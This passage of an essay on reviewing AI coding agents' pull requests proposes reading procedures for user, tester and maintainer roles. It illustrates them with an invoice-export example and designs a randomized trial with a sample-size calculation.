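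The persona review found 44.9 per cent of the defects, while the plain reviews averaged 50.4 per cent and took a fifth of the time. Part of the loss came from merging the findings from the persona review's separate stages. When Farrag added those findings back, its rate rose to 52.0 per cent, although a longer list also gives more chances for a false match.

Farrag then compared the persona report with the combined findings of the three plain reviews:

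| Defect | Found by both | Only by plain reviews | Only by persona review | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 67 | 31 | 9 | 34 |
| Conflict with the conversation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 138 |
| Visible in the document | 112 | 19 | 0 | 10 |

Repeating a plain review was the better use of time. Three plain reviews found 51 defects that the personas missed and took less time in total than one persona review.

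But nine of the eleven defects that only the personas found were omissions, and a fourth plain review would probably not have found that many. When two plain reviews missed an omission, the third found it in only 11 of 140 cases. At that rate, a fourth would find about 3 of the 43 omissions that the first three missed. This suggests that the roles led the model to some omissions it would otherwise have overlooked, though the numbers are small, Farrag ran the persona review only once per document, and a few of the matches may be false.

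The material the reviewer could compare the document with mattered much more. The plain reviewer found 94.8 per cent of the omissions when it also received the conversation behind the design, and 62.4 per cent when it did not. However, Farrag's scripted conversations stated every removed decision explicitly, while the conversation behind the invoice export is seven words long.

Results on code also favour cheaper methods over adding agents. In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues had several agents refine, pool or divide up reviews, which improved detection by up to 4.7 per cent at 5.55 times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore more improved detection by up to 5.8 per cent and cost 10 per cent more.

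Using different products may add more variety than using different roles. Together, the three agents that reviewed instruction files raised 132 of the concerns that people raised, but only 3 of those appeared in all three agents' reviews. The products differed in both model and software, so the cause of the variety is unclear. By contrast, Ferris and Bonilla note that the reviewing agents in their case came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, and may have shared its blind spots.

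None of these experiments tested perspective-based reading as Basili and colleagues designed it, with readers required to build something. A persona is mainly an instruction about what to care about. Agents can build things with little effort, but they seem to do little of it during a review unless someone tells them to. In CRBugBench, the agent with Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7 per cent of its turns, and agents spent most of their turns reading and searching. An agent instructed to run the invoice export with several hundred invoices would discover a 100-invoice limit without having to suspect one. An agent instructed to write the help page might come back with a question about drafts, which someone at the company could answer in a minute.

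## Procedures rebuilt for agent diffs, and a trial to test them

A team that keeps the method behind perspective-based reading but discards the old scenarios has to write new ones. The three procedures below follow Basili and colleagues' recipe, so each has an emphasis, a product for the reader to make, and questions. They are invented for illustration, and nobody has tested them.

None of these procedures starts from the agent's work report, because a reader who starts there will seldom learn what is missing. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. That isn't alarming in itself, because a summary has to be shorter than a log, but only 5.3 per cent of the 20,641 claims in the reports concerned something the agent had not done.

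### The user's reader

This reader's emphasis is what somebody will do with the finished feature. The product is a list of required behaviour, which the reader writes before opening the diff, the description or the tests:

1. Read the prompt and any linked issue, then try the part of the existing software where the feature will go.
2. Write down what the user does from start to finish, including what they do with the result afterwards.
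3. Beside each step, write what the change must do, and what supports that requirement: the prompt, the existing software, a written rule or nothing.
4. Send the unsupported lines to whoever wrote the prompt.
5. Open the pull request and try every line in the running software.

These are the questions for the third step. Who may do this, and whose data should they get? What if there is nothing to show, or far more than usual? Should the result match what was on the screen? What would make it useless for the user's purpose?

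The reader stops writing after ten minutes, or earlier if another pass through the user's steps adds nothing. The review ends when every line the reader wrote is marked present, absent or waiting for an answer.

Slides from a UT Austin course on coding agents similarly advise naming the evidence that will decide acceptance "before you have a diff to like". *Experimentation with usage-based reading* (Thelin, Erlansson and colleagues, 2003) studied inspections guided by use cases, which describe how people will use a system. For design documents, use cases written in advance worked better than ones that inspectors developed while preparing. This is some reason not to have the reader start with a blank page. The author of the prompt could write the list before the agent starts, or the reader could adapt one from an earlier export.

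### The tester's reader

The tester's emphasis is how anyone would know that the change works. The product is a set of test cases with expected results:

1. Take each required behaviour from the user's list, or from the prompt if there is no list, and write an ordinary case for it with specific data.
2. Add an awkward case, such as no data, one item more than a limit allows, or data that belongs to somebody else.
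3. Only then open the agent's tests. Match each case with a test that would fail if the behaviour broke.
4. Run the cases that have no match, and report the missing tests that the project ought to keep.

Two of the questions come almost directly from the original tester's scenario. Is it clear what result counts as passing? Could a programmer read the requirement another way? The other three are specific to agents. Would the agent's test still pass if somebody deleted the code it is supposed to check? Does the test use the real service or a stand-in? Did the change edit or remove any existing test?

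The tester stops when every behaviour has an ordinary case and an awkward case, and each case has either a matching test or a result from running it.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a controlled experiment in which reviewers read either the tests or the production code first. Those who began with the tests found more defects in the tests and the same proportion in the production code. This supports reading tests early, but those reviewers were reading somebody else's tests. The tester in this procedure waits to read the agent's tests, because a person who has just seen the agent's two invoices may find it harder to think of other cases. That is a guess, which a small experiment could check.

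### The maintainer's reader

This reader's emphasis is what the rest of the project expects of a change like this one. The product is a table of everything the nearest existing feature touches, with a mark for whether the diff touches the equivalent:

1. Search the project for the existing feature most like the new one.
2. List what it calls and what refers to it, including tests, documentation, settings and logs.
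3. Mark each row as present in the diff, unnecessary here, or missing.
4. Look for the missing items in a second similar feature. If both features have an item, report it as missing. If only one does, ask whether the new feature needs it.

While filling in the table, the reader asks where the older feature checks permissions, what it records, which files would mention the new feature if a colleague had added it, and whether the agent has rewritten something the older feature gets from shared code.

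The maintainer stops when every row has a mark and every missing item has been through the fourth step. If they find no similar feature after five minutes of searching, they say so and stop.

GitHub's documentation suggests asking the agent which similar features it modelled its code on. The answer may save some searching, but the reader should still choose a feature for comparison independently. An agent that copied a feature without an audit log would presumably name that feature, and comparing the new code with it would not reveal the missing log.

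Some evidence supports asking the last of the maintainer's questions. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents often ignore chances to reuse existing code, while reviewers' comments on their work tend to be neutral or positive. According to Farrag, that study covered a single Python project. In Farrag's own data, the odds of a review comment naming code outside the change rise by about 35 per cent with each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Large projects may therefore benefit most from this procedure, although the nearest feature is also hardest to find in them.

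### The three readers on the invoice export

Suppose the agent's code exports only the first 100 invoices and writes nothing to the audit log. It does restrict customers to their own invoices, but no test checks this, so a later change could remove the restriction without anyone noticing.

The user's reader imagines a customer who needs a year's invoices for an accountant. The list will include "The file contains every invoice", which the prompt supports, and "The file leaves out drafts", which has no support. The reader asks whoever wrote the prompt about the second line, then exports 250 invoices and gets a file with 100.

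The tester writes a case with two customers, one of whom has 101 invoices. The expected file has 101 rows, none of them from the other customer. Running the case shows that a row is missing and that the other customer's invoices stay hidden. The agent's only test has one user with two invoices, so it doesn't cover this case, and the tester reports that the project has no test for it.

The maintainer opens the customer export and finds a permission check, a call that writes to the audit log, a help page and some tests. The diff has no call to the audit log, but the payment export does, so the maintainer reports the call as missing.

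| What the agent left out | User's reader | Tester's reader | Maintainer's reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows after the first 100 | Finds it by trying a long list | Finds it | Finds it only if the older exports load their data differently |
| Audit log entry | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Test that other users' invoices stay hidden | Misses it, because the export behaves correctly | Finds it | Finds it if an older export has such a test |

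The example was invented alongside the procedures, so it suits them. The table shows how the procedures are supposed to work, but not how often a tired reviewer would succeed with them.

### One reader working alone

A lone reader should write the user's list first, because seeing the diff would bias it. Next, the reader adds lines from the nearest existing feature that could not have come from the prompt, such as the audit log entry. The reader then ranks the combined list by how much harm each omission would do and works down from the top, writing a test case for each line, until time runs out. Working from one list instead of three separate products may spare the reader some confusion about roles.

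The ranking comes from usage-based reading. In *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin gave 23 master's students a design for a taxi management system with 38 faults. Eleven traced ranked use cases through the design, and the other twelve used a checklist. On average, the students with use cases found 75 per cent more of the faults that mattered most to users. The checklist readers found 62.5 per cent more of the least important ones.

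That is a good tradeoff for a reviewer with little time. However, the students had a requirements document to compare the design with, and someone else had written and ranked their use cases. In the 2003 experiments, usage-based reading was no better than a checklist for reviewing requirements documents.

For the invoice export, the first item would be that nobody sees another customer's invoices. The missing rows would come soon after, since an accountant might not notice that a file is incomplete. The help page would be near the bottom, and a reader with 15 minutes might never reach it.

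### Published advice, and when to use a checklist

Recent advice on reviewing agents' changes overlaps with these procedures in several places. GitHub warns about errors in pagination (splitting a long list into pages) and missing permission checks, both of which can get past a project's tests. Its guide has reviewers trace one critical path and check what happens with empty and maximum input. In the invoice export, that path runs through the code that loads the invoices, so a reviewer could well find the limit of 100, but nothing on the path would lead them to the audit log.

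Anthropic publishes a sample set of review instructions with separate passes for bugs, security, and compliance with the specification, the plan and the team's design principles. This resembles giving each reader a distinct duty. The compliance pass can only check code against what those documents contain, so it depends on how well they are written. Anthropic also advises engineers to correct the plan before the agent writes code and to save the approved version for later checks.

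Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, would refuse to review a change without a stated purpose and proof that somebody ran it. Osmani also recommends reading changes to tests more carefully than the code, and using mutation testing, in which a tool breaks lines of code to see whether any test fails. Mutation testing automates the tester's question about deleted code, but it wouldn't find the missing audit log entry because it only alters existing code.

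Gong and colleagues suggest checking whether the description is very short for the amount of code and whether it still contains template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). These checks take seconds and can prevent a full review of an unfinished draft. Someone other than the user's reader should do them, or the user's reader should do them after the list is finished.

Most of this advice is about what reviewers should look at. The rebuilt procedures also require them to write something down first. This takes time, and the evidence is mixed on whether having reviewers produce something improves how they read.

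A plain checklist is therefore the better choice for many changes. If a team's agents keep omitting the same few duties, such as changelog entries and help pages, a reviewer can go through a list of them in a minute without training. The taxi experiment also suggests that checklists are good at catching minor faults. For some items a script would be even better, since it can, for example, reject every pull request that lacks a changelog entry. When a change only updates a version number, the list of required behaviour would have one line and not be worth writing.

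The procedures seem most worthwhile for a change that adds something users will rely on and resembles an existing feature. The invoice export is such a change, but a team could reasonably start with a checklist there too and see what it misses.

### A trial

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviews 50 announcements, essays, policies and similar documents about changing how projects handle agents' work. None of the measurements in those documents tested whether a proposed change improves review. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which developers review agents' changes using either the diff alone or the diff plus the prompt, a short rationale or the full session record. They will measure defects found, false positives, review time and whether reviewers accept the right changes. Because the experiment varies what reviewers see, it would not show how they should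 read it.

A trial of reading methods could assign reviewers at random to three groups:

- **Ad hoc:** they review as they normally would.
- **Checklist:** they get the questions from all three procedures in a single list, with no set order and nothing to write except comments.
- **Rebuilt procedures:** they follow the order for a lone reader and hand in their lists and test cases.

All three groups should hear that the agent may have left out something necessary. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers to look for security problems had a very large effect. If only one group received such a hint, nobody could tell whether the hint or the procedure had helped. The checklist group similarly has the same questions as the procedures group, so that a difference between them would come from the order of work and from building things.

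Each reviewer would use one method throughout, so practice could not favour one method as it may have at NASA.

#### Changes with known omissions

The trial should use real agent-written pull requests with omissions known to the experimenters. They could find these through the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, although omissions that a user has already noticed may be unusually easy to find. They could also look at later changes that only add lines. Some of these fix omissions that got past the first review, which may be unusually hard to find. A mixture would be fairer than either source alone.

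The answer key should record the severity of each omission, because some matter much more than others. A rubric in *The Verification Horizon* could serve as a model. Its scale for edge cases runs from sufficient coverage to gaps that make the user's task impossible to complete.

Each reviewer would read three changes, two with three known omissions each and one with none. They would get one of the two incomplete changes with its short prompt, and the other with a full specification that states the missing requirements among many others. Half the reviewers would get the specification with the first incomplete change and half with the second. If the procedures help only when reviewers have a specification, the old objection about faults in the specification was right.

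A specification also takes longer to read. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared instructions issued from an agent's report alone, from a report with missing facts restored, and from a matched version with facts already known. The trial could likewise add background to the short prompt that has no bearing on the omissions, such as how to start the application.

Reviewers would work on private copies of the projects, because the later fixes are public and anybody could look them up.

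#### Time and false alarms

Every reviewer gets 40 minutes per change, including time spent writing lists. Without this limit, a gain could come from extra time rather than from the method, as may have happened with the guided checklist on the small jEdit change.

The trial should count false alarms because a procedure that encourages long lists will find more omissions through volume alone. Suppose two reviewers both find all three omissions, one with 5 comments and the other with 20. If each false alarm takes two minutes to dismiss, the team spends 4 minutes on the first reviewer's false alarms and 34 on the second's. The change without known omissions shows how often each method raises problems where there are probably none.

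Questions are harder to score. "Does this write to the audit log?" should count as finding the omission. "Should the file include drafts?" needs its own category if the project's owners agree that somebody should decide it, because it is then neither a known omission nor a false alarm.

Blind marking, as at NASA, would work if the markers see only the final comments, because a list of required behaviour would reveal which group the reviewer was in. The NASA experimenters also revised their defect lists after several rounds of marking, then marked the pilot's reviews again. Revising the lists will matter even more with real pull requests, because reviewers are bound to find omissions that the experimenters missed.

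### How many reviewers

Suppose checklist readers find 40 per cent of the omissions and the trial should be able to detect a rise to 55 per cent. The baseline roughly matches *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), in which ad hoc readers found about 43 per cent of the defects in code and checklist readers about 35 per cent, a difference that was not significant. A 15-point gain would equal the best of the three Bosch results.

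With a two-sided test at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real), the number of independent observations in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.15²

where 0.475 is the average of the two rates. The bracket comes to about 1.97, its square to 3.89, and n to 173.

Each observation is one reviewer's chance to find one omission, and each reviewer has six. A reviewer's six results are not independent, because a good reviewer tends to find several omissions. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If it is 0.2, the required number of observations grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. Each group then needs 346 observations, which takes 58 reviewers, or 174 across the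 three groups.

Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumption changed | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| The rise is from 40 to 50 per cent | 130 |
| The rise is from 7 to 12 per cent, as with omissions in the Brazilian replications | 180 |
| The intraclass correlation is 0.1 | 44 |
| The intraclass correlation is 0.4 | 87 |
| Each reviewer has twelve omissions to find | 47 |
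| Two comparisons share the 5 per cent significance level | 70 |

The biggest worry is the baseline detection rate, because the trial would need far more people if it were as low as on the jEdit changes. A pilot should come first, so that the experimenters can replace omissions that nearly everybody or nearly nobody finds. Lengthening the sessions to double the omissions per reviewer would save only 11 people in each group.

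The experimenters can avoid the last row of the table by naming one main comparison in advance. The natural choice is the procedures against the checklist, because a team would otherwise use a checklist. With the same 174 people, the trial could also show whether the procedures' advantage over the checklist depends on having a specification, but only if the advantage changes by roughly 19 points or more.

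Basili and colleagues expected 12 to 18 developers per run, at a cost of at least US$500 per person per day. With 14 reviewers in each group, this trial could reliably detect only a rise of about 30 points, and no reading technique has come close to that on code. Recruiting 174 people is difficult but not absurd, since Braz and colleagues recruited 150. Each person would spend two and a half hours, including half an hour of training, for a total of 435 hours, or about $43,500 at $100 an hour.

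Someone other than the procedures' designers should run the trial and teach the methods, because earlier work shows signs of researcher bias. The designers should also publish the procedures and the questions before the trial starts, so that they can't blame a poor result on tailoring. If the procedures beat ad hoc reading but not the checklist, a team should use the procedures' questions and skip the lists and test cases.
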